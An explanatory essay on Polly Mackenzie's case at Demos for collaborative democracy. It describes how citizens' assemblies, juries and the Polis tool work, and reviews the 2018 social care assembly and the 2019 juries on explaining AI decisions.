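# Polly Mackenzie on citizen participation and deliberation in technology policy

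## Polly Mackenzie, Demos and how citizen deliberation works

Polly Mackenzie is a British policy adviser and writer who led the think tank Demos from January 2018 to 2022. In papers she wrote there, she argued that governments should make policy together with citizens, because neither party politics nor expert rule can settle hard questions alone. Her argument is part of a wider case for participation, which means any way for citizens to help make policy beyond voting. Much of that case concerns deliberation, or discussion in which people hear evidence, weigh trade-offs and give reasons before they reach a judgement. The best-known setting for deliberation is the citizens' assembly, in which organisers pick a group of ordinary people by lottery, give them several days to consider the evidence, and ask them for recommendations.

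Mackenzie worked in government before she turned to citizen deliberation. After two years as a business journalist, she joined the Liberal Democrats as a policy adviser in 2004. From 2006 she worked for Nick Clegg, who became the party's leader the following year. Clegg took the party into coalition with the Conservatives in 2010, and Mackenzie helped write the coalition agreement, according to Shift Design, whose board she later chaired. She was Clegg's director of policy for the coalition's full five years, while he was Deputy Prime Minister.

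She then helped set up the Women's Equality Party and became founding director of the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a charity that works on the link between financial difficulty and mental health problems. She left the charity to run Demos. In July 2022 she moved to the University of the Arts London (UAL) as chief social purpose officer, and stayed until 2025. Zinc, a company that backs science start-ups, now lists her as co-founder and chief executive of its Zinc Innovation Partners arm. She also appears on *How To Win An Election*, a podcast from The Times, and writes a weekly Substack newsletter, *How to Run a Country*.

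Demos is a charity with no public authority that publishes research and tries to persuade governments to act on it. Martin Jacques, a former editor of Marxism Today, and Geoff Mulgan founded it in 1993, and in its early years many people thought it close to Tony Blair's Labour Party. It calls itself cross-party, with some reason. David Cameron launched one of its inquiries in 2010, when he led the Conservatives, and Mackenzie came to it from the Liberal Democrats. Demos was working on technology well before she arrived. In 2012 it set up the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media, which studies how digital technology affects politics. In *Associate Director (Digital Policy)*, a job advertisement of October 2026, Demos described its mission as upgrading British democracy.

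Under Mackenzie, Demos also consulted the public directly. During the pandemic she convened Renew Normal, which the Health Foundation's *Polly MacKenzie* describes as a "national conversation" on how Britain should change. APO's *Polly Mackenzie*, a page in an Australian library of policy reports, credits her with two publications from that period. One gathered stories and ideas from nearly 12,000 people about life under lockdown, and the other reported a poll of more than 10,000.

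Her argument, and what Demos did with the subject after her, can be followed through these works:

- July 2021: Mackenzie (2021), *The Social State*, on public services.
- Complete by March 2022: Mackenzie's series of four papers, made up of *Making Democracy Work*, *Living in the Exponential Age*, *The Humble Policy Maker* and *The Gravitational State*. They contain her case against party politics and expert rule.
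- July 2024: the *Citizens' White Paper* (2024), by Miriam Levin, Polly Curtis, Sarah Castell and Hana Kapetanovic, with proposals for bringing citizens into national policymaking.
- Late 2025: Mackenzie's newsletter post "There aren't any levers", which Mabbett (2026), in *In Defence of Quiet Politics*, discusses.
- October 2026: Demos' *Work in Progress* (2026), on democracy in the age of AI.

The date for the four-paper series comes from UAL (2022). When UAL's press office announced Mackenzie's appointment in March 2022, it listed the last three papers among her recent publications.

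Demos produced the *Citizens' White Paper* with Involve, a public participation charity, two years after Mackenzie had left. The paper is easily credited to her because co-author Polly Curtis, who succeeded her as chief executive, shares her first name, and because the vocabulary overlaps. Mackenzie called for "collaborative democracy", by which she meant government that solves problems in ways that build citizens' ability to handle them. In the white paper, Levin and colleagues use the same phrase for politicians, experts and citizens working in partnership, which puts less weight on building citizens' skills.

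### How a citizens' assembly runs

A citizens' assembly is one kind of mini-public, a group chosen by lottery (known as sortition) to deliberate on a public question. A public body convenes the assembly and sets its question. In Britain that body has usually been a local council, though select committees, the groups of MPs who scrutinise government departments, have sponsored larger ones. Two committees did so in 2018 on how to fund adult social care in England, and six did so in 2020 for Climate Assembly UK, on how the country could reach net zero emissions by 2050. The Institute for Government, a think tank, says in its explainer *Citizens' assemblies* that an advisory group of people with differing views often oversees the process, helping to shape the topic and check the material for balance.

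Organisers first invite people at random, usually by post. Most recipients do not reply, and those who do are seldom representative of the population. The organisers therefore hold a second lottery among the volunteers, with quotas for traits such as age, gender, ethnicity and social class, and sometimes for where people live.

Suppose a town council wants an assembly of 100, and 35 per cent of the town's adults have a degree. The council sends out 10,000 invitations, of which about 3,500 reach graduates and 6,500 reach everyone else. Graduates are keener to take part, so 240 of them volunteer, compared with 160 people without degrees. A plain lottery among the 400 volunteers would seat about 60 graduates and 40 others. The council instead reserves 35 seats for graduates and 65 for people without degrees, and draws lots within each group.

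| Invented figures | Share of the town | Volunteers | Seats | Each volunteer's chance of a seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 35% | 240 | 35 | about 15% |
| No degree | 65% | 160 | 65 | about 41% |

A volunteer without a degree therefore has nearly three times a graduate's chance of a seat, and the assembly matches the town on education. Real organisers balance several traits at once on the same principle, usually with software. The quotas correct only for the traits organisers count. If 70 per cent of the volunteers in both groups voted at the last council election, against 40 per cent of the town, the assembly will still contain about 70 voters unless the council adds a quota for voting.

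Before the first session, the organisers ask members what help they need to attend, such as support with a disability or caring duties.

In the early sessions, members learn about the question by hearing presentations from experts, organisations with a stake in it and advocates of competing answers, and then questioning them. The advisory group matters most at this stage, since members who hear a one-sided case have little other information to rely on. Organisers may put the presentations online for outsiders to inspect, but the members' discussions stay private.

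Members then discuss the question in small groups and in full session. Facilitators who do not work for the convening body run these discussions and help members consider one another's views and the drawbacks of each option. At Climate Assembly UK, for instance, members had to weigh the convenience of flying against its emissions, and they recommended higher prices for people who fly more often.

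In the last phase, members draw up recommendations and decide which to adopt, often by vote. The social care assembly wrote a set of principles for funding care and voted on them. A 2019–20 Scottish assembly on the country's future agreed a ten-point "vision" and 60 recommendations.

The convening body decides what happens next. Ireland has a formal procedure in which the recommendations go to a dedicated parliamentary committee, which considers them and reports to the government. The government may refuse a recommendation, but it has to give its reasons, and it sets a timetable for carrying out the ones it accepts. A British select committee that convenes an assembly has less power, because it can only press ministers to change policy.

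Levin and colleagues set a minimum of 30 hours, or four days, for a good-quality assembly, though most take longer. The Institute for Government analysed the OECD's database of deliberative events. The 89 assemblies in it averaged 85 members and nine days of meetings, spread over 17 weeks. The average cost was about £758,000, although not every organiser reported a figure.

### Juries, panels, polls, consultations and referendums

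Other ways of consulting the public differ from an assembly in who takes part, what participants learn before they answer, and what effect their answers can have.

| Method | Who takes part | What they learn first | What power the result has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Roughly 50 to 200 people, by sortition | Evidence from several sides, over days, with discussion | Advice to the convening body |
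| Citizens' jury | A smaller group, by sortition | Much the same, in less time and often on a narrower question | Advice to the convening body |
| Citizens' panel | A group that officials recruit to advise them, sometimes repeatedly | Anything from a survey question to full deliberation | Advice, sometimes over years |
| Consultation | Anyone who chooses to respond | The official document, plus what they already know | Officials consider the responses |
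| Opinion poll | A sample of the public, often a thousand or more | Usually nothing beyond the question | Information only |
| Referendum | Every eligible voter who turns out | Whatever campaigns and the media supply | A decision, where the law makes it binding |

The line between a jury and an assembly is a matter of convention, and organisers could use either name for a mid-sized event with almost no change in procedure. Levin and colleagues describe a jury as 12 to 24 people who meet for two to four days. The 231 juries in the OECD's database averaged 46 people, five days and a cost of about £84,000.

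"Panel" is used even more loosely. The Institute for Government groups panels with juries as small, fairly short events. Levin and colleagues use the word for a standing body of hundreds or thousands of people. Officials can consult it many times, call smaller groups from it to deliberate, and replace members over time so that it still resembles the population. A report that a government has "set up a citizens' panel" could therefore refer to either.

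Polls also use samples, but much bigger ones. For the *Citizens' White Paper*, Demos polled 2,073 people over three days in June 2024. On a question that splits the country evenly, a random sample of that size will usually be within about two percentage points of the true figure, whereas a random group of 100 could easily be ten points out. But the poll measures opinions people already hold, while an assembly reports what its members concluded after days of evidence and argument that most of the public has not heard. The two can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

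In a consultation, officials publish a proposal, usually with a list of questions, and let anyone answer rather than selecting a sample. Respondents range from trade associations with legal departments to individuals with a complaint. They may know a lot about the subject, but they answer separately and don't have to address one another's objections.

Referendums reach the most people, and their legal force varies. The Act behind Britain's 2011 referendum on the voting system required ministers to bring in the new system if voters backed it, but voters rejected it. The Act behind the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union imposed no such duty, although the government had promised to carry out the result.

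When a method stops short of a binding vote, its influence depends largely on what officials promise beforehand. Levin and colleagues grade those promises on a five-step scale from the International Association for Public Participation: inform, consult, involve, collaborate, empower. Officials who "consult" promise to listen and to report back on the range of views they heard. Those who "involve" the public promise to reflect its concerns in the options they draw up, and those who "collaborate" promise to build its advice into the decision as far as possible. Officials who "empower" the public promise to do whatever it decides. Levin and colleagues want government to involve and collaborate with the public, but to leave final decisions on national policy to elected politicians.

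A government can also use several methods in turn. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution's ban on abortion, a parliamentary committee examined the recommendation, and voters decided the question in a 2018 referendum.

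## Mackenzie's case against party politics and expert rule

Mackenzie's four Demos papers make one continuous argument, which begins with trust. In *Making Democracy Work*, she argues that democracy succeeds only where citizens trust one another and the state. Trust makes people willing to look after each other, which a country needs alongside open markets and individual freedom. According to Demos's summary, a well-designed democracy can also create trust, because it gives citizens a common endeavour and makes the state more legitimate in their eyes.

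If democracy and trust support each other, they can also decline together. In *Living in the Exponential Age*, Mackenzie describes about a dozen trends, including technological ones, that she thinks are breaking society into isolated individuals and opposing tribes. According to APO's summary, making policy by consensus gets harder as the interests of different groups diverge. She concludes that the state has to respond.

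In *The Humble Policy Maker*, Mackenzie argues that the state is currently making things worse, because partisan thinking divides citizens by treating policy as a contest between sides, and technocracy patronises them by treating public problems as ones for experts to solve on their behalf. Her alternative, set out in *The Gravitational State*, is collaborative democracy. She argues that society doesn't hold together by accident, so the state should use this approach to pull people together, as gravity does.

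A reader could accept the first two papers and still see no need for citizens to help make policy, because a government might try to rebuild trust just by running hospitals well. Mackenzie's case for participation therefore depends on whether parties and experts do the damage she describes and whether involving citizens would repair it.

### The case for parties and experts

Party politics does several things that a citizens' assembly cannot. Parties combine thousands of separate questions into a few programmes that voters can compare. Voters can remove a party that governs badly, but they cannot vote out an assembly. Losing parties also have good reason to look for the winners' mistakes.

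Party loyalty also gets people to turn up. In RSA's *Rebalancing the policy and politics arms race* (2019), a former Labour Party head of policy recalls a campaign colleague telling him in 1996 that "balloons and whirly hats win elections". He worries that competition between parties is moving away from careful policymaking. But he also calls legitimacy critical to any policy's success, and governments usually gain legitimacy by winning elections.

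Many citizens may be content with that arrangement. The British Academy's *Building a new politics* describes a group of academics who believe that people don't necessarily want a more active role in politics and simply want to be able to trust politicians to decide for them. These academics would repair elections and parties before trying anything new. The Institute for Government also looks to politicians for the remedy. It thinks recent leaders have lacked the courage to spell out trade-offs and the skill to say where the country should be going. A prime minister with both might have less need of an assembly.

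The argument for experts is that policies have counterintuitive effects. A tax rise can bring in less than simple arithmetic suggests, because people change their behaviour to avoid it. Politicians also have reasons to favour quick results. The Bank of England has set interest rates since 1997, partly because a minister facing an election is tempted to cut them. On this view, more public involvement would bring back the pressures that expert bodies exist to resist.

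### How Mackenzie changed her mind

Mackenzie was once drawn to both views. In *How I learned the Tories weren't evil*, published in UnHerd, she traces her dislike of the Conservatives to election night in 1992, when she sat up with her father and shared his despair at Labour's defeat. When a schoolfriend later asked why she was so opposed to the party, she blamed its child support laws for setting her divorced parents against each other. She knew as she said it that this wasn't true, and writes that "the feelings came before the reasons".

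Mackenzie came to policy through journalism, where she liked seeing how rules and incentives could make a whole system work or fail. At the Liberal Democrats she had what she calls her Aaron Sorkin phase, after the creator of *The West Wing*, when she believed that cleverer, braver and more articulate people could solve any problem. In the coalition, she then worked every day beside Conservatives she came to admire. She shared an office with David Cameron's adviser Steve Hilton, who told a colleague that most opponents of elected police commissioners were establishment bores to be ignored, but that he could listen to her. She thinks this habit of listening improved government.

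In 2015 the Liberal Democrats lost 49 of their 57 seats, and their former leader Paddy Ashdown asked party workers why anyone would compromise in the national interest again. Mackenzie concluded that the public had "preferred intransigence". She still thinks politicians do better when they listen with an open mind, and admits she misses the comfort of always being right. Her experience supports cooperation as a way to govern, but also suggests that a party can lose badly at the next election for practising it.

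Her doubts about governing from above came from a different job, at the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute. In *Discussing democracy*, a 2019 interview for the market research magazine Research Live, Simms reports that Mackenzie learned far more there from dealing directly with people than she had "looking down on services from above". Mackenzie told Simms that experts should "very often be listened to" and that she was not ready to give up on evidence or truth. She objected to experts who devise the best system and then announce it, because people find evidence hard to absorb when it seems remote from their own lives, and they resent being told the answer without being taken through the reasoning.

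In the same interview she accused both sides of having "quite a dark view of human nature". She said some centrists think ordinary people are too bigoted to consult, while populists agree that people have terrible instincts and pander to those instincts. She admitted she was exaggerating for effect. In her experience at Demos, people could work through complicated political decisions if someone talked to them patiently.

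In *The Social State*, her 2021 paper on public services, Mackenzie criticises parties for competing for votes by promising more staff and buildings, a habit she calls "inputism". In their 2019 campaign, the Conservatives promised more nurses, hospitals, police officers and prison places. A healthier country with less crime would need fewer hospitals and prisons, but a politician who prevents a problem has nothing visible to show for it. Mackenzie acknowledges that public sentiment often drives these promises. This is a difficulty for her, because citizens who took part in policymaking might also ask for more hospitals.

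Some polling also supports her case. In late 2020, 52 per cent of people supported heavy spending on preparing for unlikely disasters, even if the money turned out to be wasted, and only 13 per cent opposed it. This is evidence against the idea that voters care only about the present, although they weren't asked to accept a tax rise.

### Better policy, legitimacy and stronger citizens

Mackenzie expects participation to improve policy, make decisions more legitimate and strengthen citizens. A process could do any one of these without the other two, and her evidence is better for some than for others.

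Her main example of how participation could improve policy is Universal Credit. It merged six benefits into one, usually paid monthly, and by 2019 new claimants were waiting five weeks for their first payment. She told Simms that it would work much better if a real understanding of claimants' lives had shaped it. This is plausible, since someone with no savings and a weekly wage could have told officials what a five-week gap would do. But Mackenzie doesn't compare it with a benefit that officials designed with claimants. The example also supports consulting the people who use a service, which requires neither sortition nor much deliberation. A random group of 100 adults in 2019 would have included only a few people on Universal Credit.

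Mackenzie uses tuition fees as her example of a policy that lacked legitimacy. She thought them great policy economically but a political disaster, because young people feel burdened by the idea of owing £50,000. Graduates repay only a share of what they earn above a threshold, and the government eventually writes off the rest, so the loan works rather like a tax. Experts could defend this design and still fail to make it feel fair. Another explanation for the anger is that Liberal Democrat candidates had pledged in 2010 to vote against any rise in fees, and the coalition then nearly tripled the maximum. More public discussion of student finance might have done little for voters who felt that Clegg, Mackenzie's former employer, had broken his word.

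Mackenzie rejects referendums for complicated questions, although they too are usually defended as legitimate because everyone can vote in them. She objects that they force a choice between two answers. She told Simms that Cameron had called the 2016 vote on the European Union to heal divisions in his party. Campaigners could then use targeted digital advertising to offer each voter the Brexit that voter wanted, but no government could deliver all of these versions. Unlike a shopper, who gets what she chooses, a citizen gets what everyone decides together, which for most people is a compromise. Mackenzie wants people to face that compromise before they decide.

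Her objection is stronger against the 2016 vote than against referendums in general. Before Ireland's 2018 vote on abortion, a citizens' assembly had studied the question and the government had published an outline of the law it would introduce, so voters had a much better idea of what they would get.

Demos also polled more than 2,000 adults with the research company Opinium for its Optimism Project, and 76 per cent wanted politicians from different parties to work together more. Mackenzie can fairly cite that result against partisanship, but it is little evidence for participation, because politicians could cooperate without involving the public.

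*The Social State* contains the fullest evidence for Mackenzie's claim that participation strengthens citizens. She describes Healthier Fleetwood, a programme in one of the most deprived areas of the country. Residents helped to design it, and it brings them together in groups for activities such as gardening and singing. Attendance at accident and emergency departments fell by 20 per cent, while in the surrounding areas it rose by nearly 5 per cent. The difference is large, but Mackenzie doesn't say how long it took to emerge or rule out other changes to local health services as a cause. A fall in hospital visits also wouldn't show that the residents had become better at weighing public questions.

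Mackenzie acknowledges that communities don't start equal. In an August 2020 Demos poll, 61 per cent of people in the highest social grade knew their neighbours' names and contact details, compared with 36 per cent in grade D (semi-skilled and unskilled manual workers). Places with the greatest need therefore tend to have the least capacity to organise. She still doesn't want central government to take over. She argues that standardised services often suit vulnerable people badly, have failed to close the gap, and leave people with less control over their lives. Where community ties are weak, she wants public services to supply the money and organisation to build them.

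Assemblies can do little to strengthen citizens generally, because even one that transformed every member would reach about 100 people in a country with more than 50 million adults. To do that, government would have to involve citizens through the schools, clinics and jobcentres they already use, which are the settings Mackenzie concentrates on in *The Social State*.

Demos has since become more cautious about what participation has achieved. In *How to reverse the democratic doom loop and start a hope loop*, Levin draws on years of running deliberative events and concedes that, after more than two decades in Britain, such methods have failed to improve policymaking, rebuild trust or strengthen citizens. She still believes they work, and blames the failure on how the political system has adopted them.

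### The 2018 Citizens' Assembly on Social Care

When Simms asked how to involve people in decisions, Mackenzie pointed to the Citizens' Assembly on Social Care. Social care is help with everyday tasks, such as washing and dressing, for older people and adults with disabilities. In England, councils pay for it only when people have few savings and assets, so some families sell a home to cover the cost. Governments of both main parties had promised reform for two decades, and any serious plan meant charging somebody more.

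The two select committees behind the assembly, one of which was the health committee chaired by Sarah Wollaston, wanted it to inform a joint inquiry. Involve ran the event. Its 47 members came from across England and met in Birmingham over two weekends in April and May 2018. The organisers balanced the group by the usual traits and also by members' views on how large the state should be, which was sensible because the question was largely about tax.

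Members favoured publicly funded care that was free at the point of use, like NHS treatment, and paid for by an earmarked tax. The committees used these findings in their June 2018 report. They proposed a "social care premium", which employers and people over 40 would pay into a dedicated fund, and said the country should aim to make personal care free.

Simms reports that Mackenzie thought the recommendations were not the most progressive, but that they and the process had "some legitimacy". Mackenzie may have been thinking that free care for everyone helps people with property most, since poorer people already qualify for council help. To her credit, she chose an example whose conclusions she didn't entirely share, because defending assemblies only when one agrees with the result is still largely partisan.

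The government's response was slow and then inconsistent. Ministers kept postponing a promised green paper, a document setting out options for reform, and never published it. In September 2021 Boris Johnson announced a tax called the Health and Social Care Levy, along with an £86,000 lifetime cap on what anyone would pay for personal care. An earmarked tax was close to what the assembly had wanted, although most of the early money was for the NHS. Liz Truss's government cancelled the levy in 2022, and in July 2024 the new Labour government dropped the cap before it took effect.

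The assembly showed that 47 strangers could agree on a tax to pay for care, which politicians had avoided for years. But there is much less evidence that their agreement gave any minister the confidence to act. Most voters had never heard of the assembly, so any legitimacy it had was largely among the MPs and policy specialists who followed it.

### Who stays for the slow work

The four papers seem to have drawn little direct criticism in print. Mackenzie's newsletter post of late 2025, "There aren't any levers", has attracted more discussion, most of it friendly. Prime ministers complain that they pull levers and nothing happens. Mackenzie replies that government has tools, but no mechanism connects them to results. Dillow agrees in *Policy-making as gardening*, quoting her description of the economy as "an aggregation of billions of decisions". He suggests that ministers think of themselves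 as gardeners, who can improve the soil but cannot dictate what grows.

Other readers have drawn different lessons from the post. In *From Command to Coordination*, written for the charity Carnegie UK, Lang (2026) concludes that communities must help to design and deliver change. Deborah Mabbett, a professor of public policy at Birkbeck, concludes that governments need to make better use of policy expertise. The post is compatible with both conclusions. If a policy's results depend on how people respond, officials need to predict the response, and they could ask either the people affected or an economist who studies them.

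An argument in Mabbett's August 2026 article bears on citizens' assemblies, though she doesn't discuss them. She writes that good policymaking is often tedious. Officials have to consult the groups with a stake in a policy, because they need those groups' support and their knowledge of the pitfalls. Most of the public will be uninterested and won't stay engaged for as long as the work takes. Those who do will include the people with the most to gain or lose.

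The political scientist Pepper Culpepper saw that as a danger. He called such policymaking "quiet politics", and argued that it lets business interests prevail unless it attracts public attention. Mabbett thinks the rise of populism has weakened this remedy. Insurgent parties with little chance of power promise instant results, and mainstream parties copy them and then fail to deliver. She also thinks quiet work can be harmless and useful. Her example is housing for older people, which could free up family homes and let more people live independently. Think tanks, MPs and a government taskforce have studied it for over a decade without much political controversy, but nothing has happened. She puts this down partly to Brexit and to the turnover of ministers, with seven prime ministers in ten years.

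Sortition answers part of Mabbett's argument. An assembly needs only a small group willing to give up a few weekends, not the attention of the whole public, and the lottery makes it hard for interested parties to pack the assembly. But its members go home when it ends. The social care assembly finished in May 2018, and six years later ministers were still reversing one another's decisions and nobody had a duty to consult its members again. A standing panel might sustain some public involvement for longer, although its members could lose interest too.

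Mackenzie's housing example raises a further problem for her case, because reformers already had workable proposals that few people opposed, and another round of public deliberation would probably have added little. Ministers needed to stay in their jobs long enough to act. Participation has more to offer when politicians fear the public's reaction. Even Rentoul (2026), in *Democracy without division*, a sceptical review of a book on government by randomly chosen citizens, accepts that assemblies helped Irish politicians overcome inertia on same-sex marriage and abortion. He is less impressed by France, where he thinks Emmanuel Macron tried and failed to use an assembly to get round opposition to green taxes on petrol.

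Mackenzie's recent writing is mostly about how government gets things done. In *Friendship is magic*, from November 2025, Mackenzie (2025) urged Downing Street to stop relying on lone geniuses and build a balanced team, including a policy director who understands the machinery of government and its limits. So she still wants experts involved, as long as no single expert is in charge.

In *The enemy is inertia*, Mackenzie (2026) drew on her involvement in a review of how the government was carrying out its 2025 plan for artificial intelligence. Progress was fast where one capable team could act alone but stalled where many parties had to act together. She calls this the "coordination ceiling", because a plan's chances of success shrink with every extra party it depends on. Collaborative democracy would have to overcome this problem, since bringing citizens into policymaking adds more parties.

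Mackenzie has looked for cases in which a fast team changed the rest of government by example alone, and has found none. She does not conclude that government should bypass everyone else, and prefers Test, Learn and Grow, a government programme that began with local authorities in ten places and tests new ways of running services with the people who use them. Some ideas that staff were confident about failed when users tried them, which she counts as a benefit of starting small. The programme offers the kind of participation she wanted for Universal Credit. It also partly answers Mabbett, because people who depend on a service have a reason to stay interested in how it works.

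## Citizen deliberation on data, algorithms and new technology

Mackenzie has published little about technology, and most of what she has said concerns its effects on politics. Demos's summary of *Making Democracy Work* mentions technological trends that are changing how people interact and how markets work. In *Living in the Exponential Age*, she blames such trends, among others, for dividing society. She cites technology as a reason to change how government makes policy in general.

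She was more specific in her 2019 interview with Simms, saying that people on social media are more likely to share an extreme post, which gives its author "this kind of endorphin kick", and that this was making political views more extreme. Later evidence is less clear. Around the 2020 American election, researchers removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Those users saw much less political news, but the researchers detected no change in how polarised their opinions were. Three months is short, and everyone else's feeds stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't prove her wrong.

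Mackenzie also worried about political advertising. She objected to the Brexit campaign's targeted promises and pointed out that nobody could make a campaign withdraw a false claim, whereas a regulator could have her advert taken down if she advertised a herbal cure for cancer. Demos had recently written a paper for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, calling for more effective regulation of political advertising. Parliament could pass such rules without convening a citizens' jury.

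Simms then asked about Nick Clegg, who had just joined Facebook as its head of global affairs. Mackenzie replied that technology companies increasingly take decisions that once belonged to nation states, so it made sense for them to hire people with experience of leading countries. She had been Clegg's adviser, so she was not a neutral judge. Her answer is also surprising because her general case for participation suggests that citizens should have a say in such decisions, though she didn't say so in the interview.

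Her other remarks are about how government uses technology. In *The Social State*, Mackenzie warns that digital-only public services would shut out people who can't get online, whose problems might then grow into crises. In a 2026 article, she discusses why parts of the government's AI plan stalled. At Demos, specialists did most of the work on technology. When the House of Lords Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies (2019) took evidence that October, the Demos witness was Alex Krasodomski-Jones, who ran Demos's Centre for the Analysis of Social Media.

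### How Polis sorts opinions

While Mackenzie was in charge of Demos, its staff tested a way of involving the public in questions about technology. In *Polis & the Political Process*, Smith, O'Brien and colleagues (2020) asked people about data-driven political campaigning, in which parties use personal data to decide which voters see which messages. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital privacy and free speech, commissioned the study. The study used Polis, an online tool that the vTaiwan project had already used to let Taiwanese citizens help write laws on digital subjects.

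Participants in Polis see one short statement at a time and click to agree, disagree or pass. They can also write their own statements of up to 140 characters, which others vote on if a moderator approves them. Nobody can reply to a statement or see who wrote it, which leaves little room for abuse.

The software converts each vote into a number, such as 1 for agree, 0 for pass and −1 for disagree, and looks for people with similar numbers. Suppose six people vote on three statements:

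| Invented votes | "Someone should check campaign claims" | "Ban online profiling of voters" | "Cut red tape for campaigns" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Bilal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cath | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Dev | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Ed | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Fay | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ann and Dev differ by 2 on profiling and by 2 on red tape, so they are 4 apart. Ann and Bilal are only 1 apart. Comparing every pair in this way puts Ann, Bilal and Cath in one group and Dev, Ed and Fay in another. Everyone is at most 1 away from each member of their own group and at least 2 away from each member of the other.

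When there are hundreds of voters and dozens of statements, Polis first reduces the votes to a two-dimensional map that places people who voted alike close together, then searches it for clusters.

The statement about checking claims had no effect on the grouping because everyone agreed with it, but it is the most useful of the three for a politician looking for common ground. Polis shows how each group voted as well as the overall result, so people can tell a consensus from the view of one large group.

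### What the 2020 study found

Smith and colleagues had a survey company, Dynata, recruit people to match the population by age, region, gender and social class, and offered them a small payment. Earlier Polis exercises had relied on whoever chose to join, and the team describes this as the first use of Polis with a nationally representative sample. Over one week in June 2020, 1,215 people took part, and the analysis covers the sample of 997 who completed the process. They cast 33,714 votes, or about 34 each, on 13 statements written by the organisers and 35 by participants.

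The software found three groups. The largest, with 38 per cent of participants, wanted stricter rules for campaigns. Its members were mostly middle class and more likely to have voted Remain than Leave. Another 35 per cent distrusted politicians and regulators alike, and tended to be working class and to have voted Leave. A younger group of 18 per cent passed on nearly a third of the statements. The software did not assign the other 9 per cent to a group.

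Ninety per cent of participants agreed that factual claims made in campaigns need checking and that politicians should answer for them. No British regulator has the power to enforce this, because the law leaves it to the media and voters to catch politicians who lie. Eighty-eight per cent supported applying the same rules to online adverts as to leaflets and television, and 62 per cent thought it should be illegal to profile people using their online data.

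These majorities are probably somewhat inflated because, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, people are more inclined to agree with a statement than to disagree with its opposite. Wording also made a large difference. 56 per cent agreed with cutting the "red tape" that stops politicians doing what their voters want, but only 32 per cent agreed that there should be less regulation to make campaigning more efficient.

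The distrustful group supported both statements, and also supported abolishing political campaigning altogether. Smith and colleagues suggest that these views are consistent if people think campaigns have no effect, because rules for campaigns would then be pointless too. In a citizens' jury, a facilitator could have asked members whether they meant this, and other jurors could have challenged them. Polis didn't allow either, and its participants heard no evidence, so the exercise was closer to an opinion poll in which respondents help write the questions than to deliberation.

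Many participants took little interest. Nearly one in three agreed that they had no strong views on the subject, and just over half of the participants' 659 comments were gibberish or irrelevant ("this is boring").

Moderation raised a more serious problem. Working-class participants submitted 25 usable comments per 100 people and middle-class participants 24, but moderators accepted 1.9 per 100 from working-class participants and 3.6 from middle-class participants. They also accepted the most from people aged 25 to 34, roughly the age of both moderators. Smith and colleagues say prejudice may have played a part. They also point out that Dynata recruited younger people first, when a comment was less likely to repeat an earlier one. That could explain the age gap but is a less obvious explanation for the class gap.

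Mackenzie later used Polis evidence herself in *The Social State*, where she reports that 86 per cent of respondents agreed that disasters once thought rare now seem more frequent. That figure came from an open consultation, so it is weaker evidence of national opinion than the 2020 study.

### Why ask citizens about technology?

Some decisions about technology, such as how to encrypt a database, are almost entirely technical, but others involve choosing between things people value. An engineer can tell a hospital how often a diagnostic system will be wrong. Citizens have as good a claim as anyone to decide how many extra errors are worth accepting for a system whose reasoning doctors can follow, because that decision cannot be made on technical grounds alone.

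Citizens may also be more willing to accept rules that people like them helped to write. Khalil (2024), in *Overcoming digital threats to democracy*, argues that the rules of the digital world often lack public legitimacy, whether companies, regulators or politicians make them. A few multinational companies control most of the platforms that democracies use, and develop them to maximise profits. Khalil thinks small, representative groups could deliberate on the resulting problems and find solutions that most people would accept. But the public would have to hear about the groups first, which was the difficulty with the social care assembly.

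People who live with a technology may also know things about it that its designers don't. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) gives examples of harm, including systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people. A warehouse worker, for example, could explain why such a system recorded a broken scanner as idleness.

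As with Universal Credit, a lottery might select few or none of the people affected, so organisers who want their knowledge have to recruit them specifically or call them as witnesses. The committee also found that people often do not know that AI is being used on them. Even those with the most at stake may therefore need to hear evidence before they can say much, which is a reason to use a jury rather than an ordinary consultation.

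### Two juries on explaining AI decisions

In early 2019 the ICO and a health research centre in Manchester asked two citizens' juries, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, how to weigh the accuracy of AI systems against how easily their decisions can be explained. A system that is easy to explain may be less accurate, and the ICO wanted to know how the public would make the trade-off. The government had asked it and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, for guidance on how organisations should explain AI decisions to the people they affect. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days.

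After hearing from expert witnesses, the jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders should go on a rehabilitation programme. For each use they chose between three imaginary systems. The most accurate gave no explanation for its decisions, the least accurate gave a full one, and the third fell in between.

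In the two medical cases, the jurors favoured accuracy over explanations. In the other two, they valued explanations at least as highly, because an explanation could show a rejected applicant how to do better next time or help someone spot bias. Professionals had often assumed that the public would put more weight on explanations in medicine than these jurors did, so the ICO learned something from the juries that it might not have learned from experts.

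The juries also partly answer the objection that technology is too complicated for ordinary people. The jurors didn't need to know how to build an AI system, just as jurors in a criminal trial don't need to know how to run a DNA test. But the organisers made the question manageable by fixing the technical facts in advance. In the same year the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that, for high-stakes decisions, systems that people can understand are often as accurate as opaque ones. If she is right, a hospital may be able to have both accuracy and explanation, and the jurors' preference for an unexplained system is little help in deciding which one to buy. A jury's conclusions about values can be sound and still be a poor guide to policy if the experts who briefed it were wrong about the technology.

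In their guidance, published in May 2020, the ICO and the Turing Institute tell organisations to consider the setting, the urgency of the decision and its effect on the person when choosing how to explain it. That fits what the jurors said, but the ICO had also consulted industry and might have reached the same position without the jurors.

### Speed, sponsors and companies

About 15 months passed between the juries and the final guidance. The jurors considered systems that each made one kind of decision. Since then, general-purpose AI that can write text and do many other tasks has come into wide use. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that the technology was developing so fast that governments and human rights protections risked being left behind.

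Deliberation is slow, so it is more useful on questions that outlast a particular product. Advice on one product may be out of date before anyone acts on it, but a rejected job applicant will want to know the reason whatever software the employer used. Organisers could also work faster by recruiting a standing panel in advance. Smith and colleagues collected their votes in a week, but they did it by leaving out the evidence and discussion.

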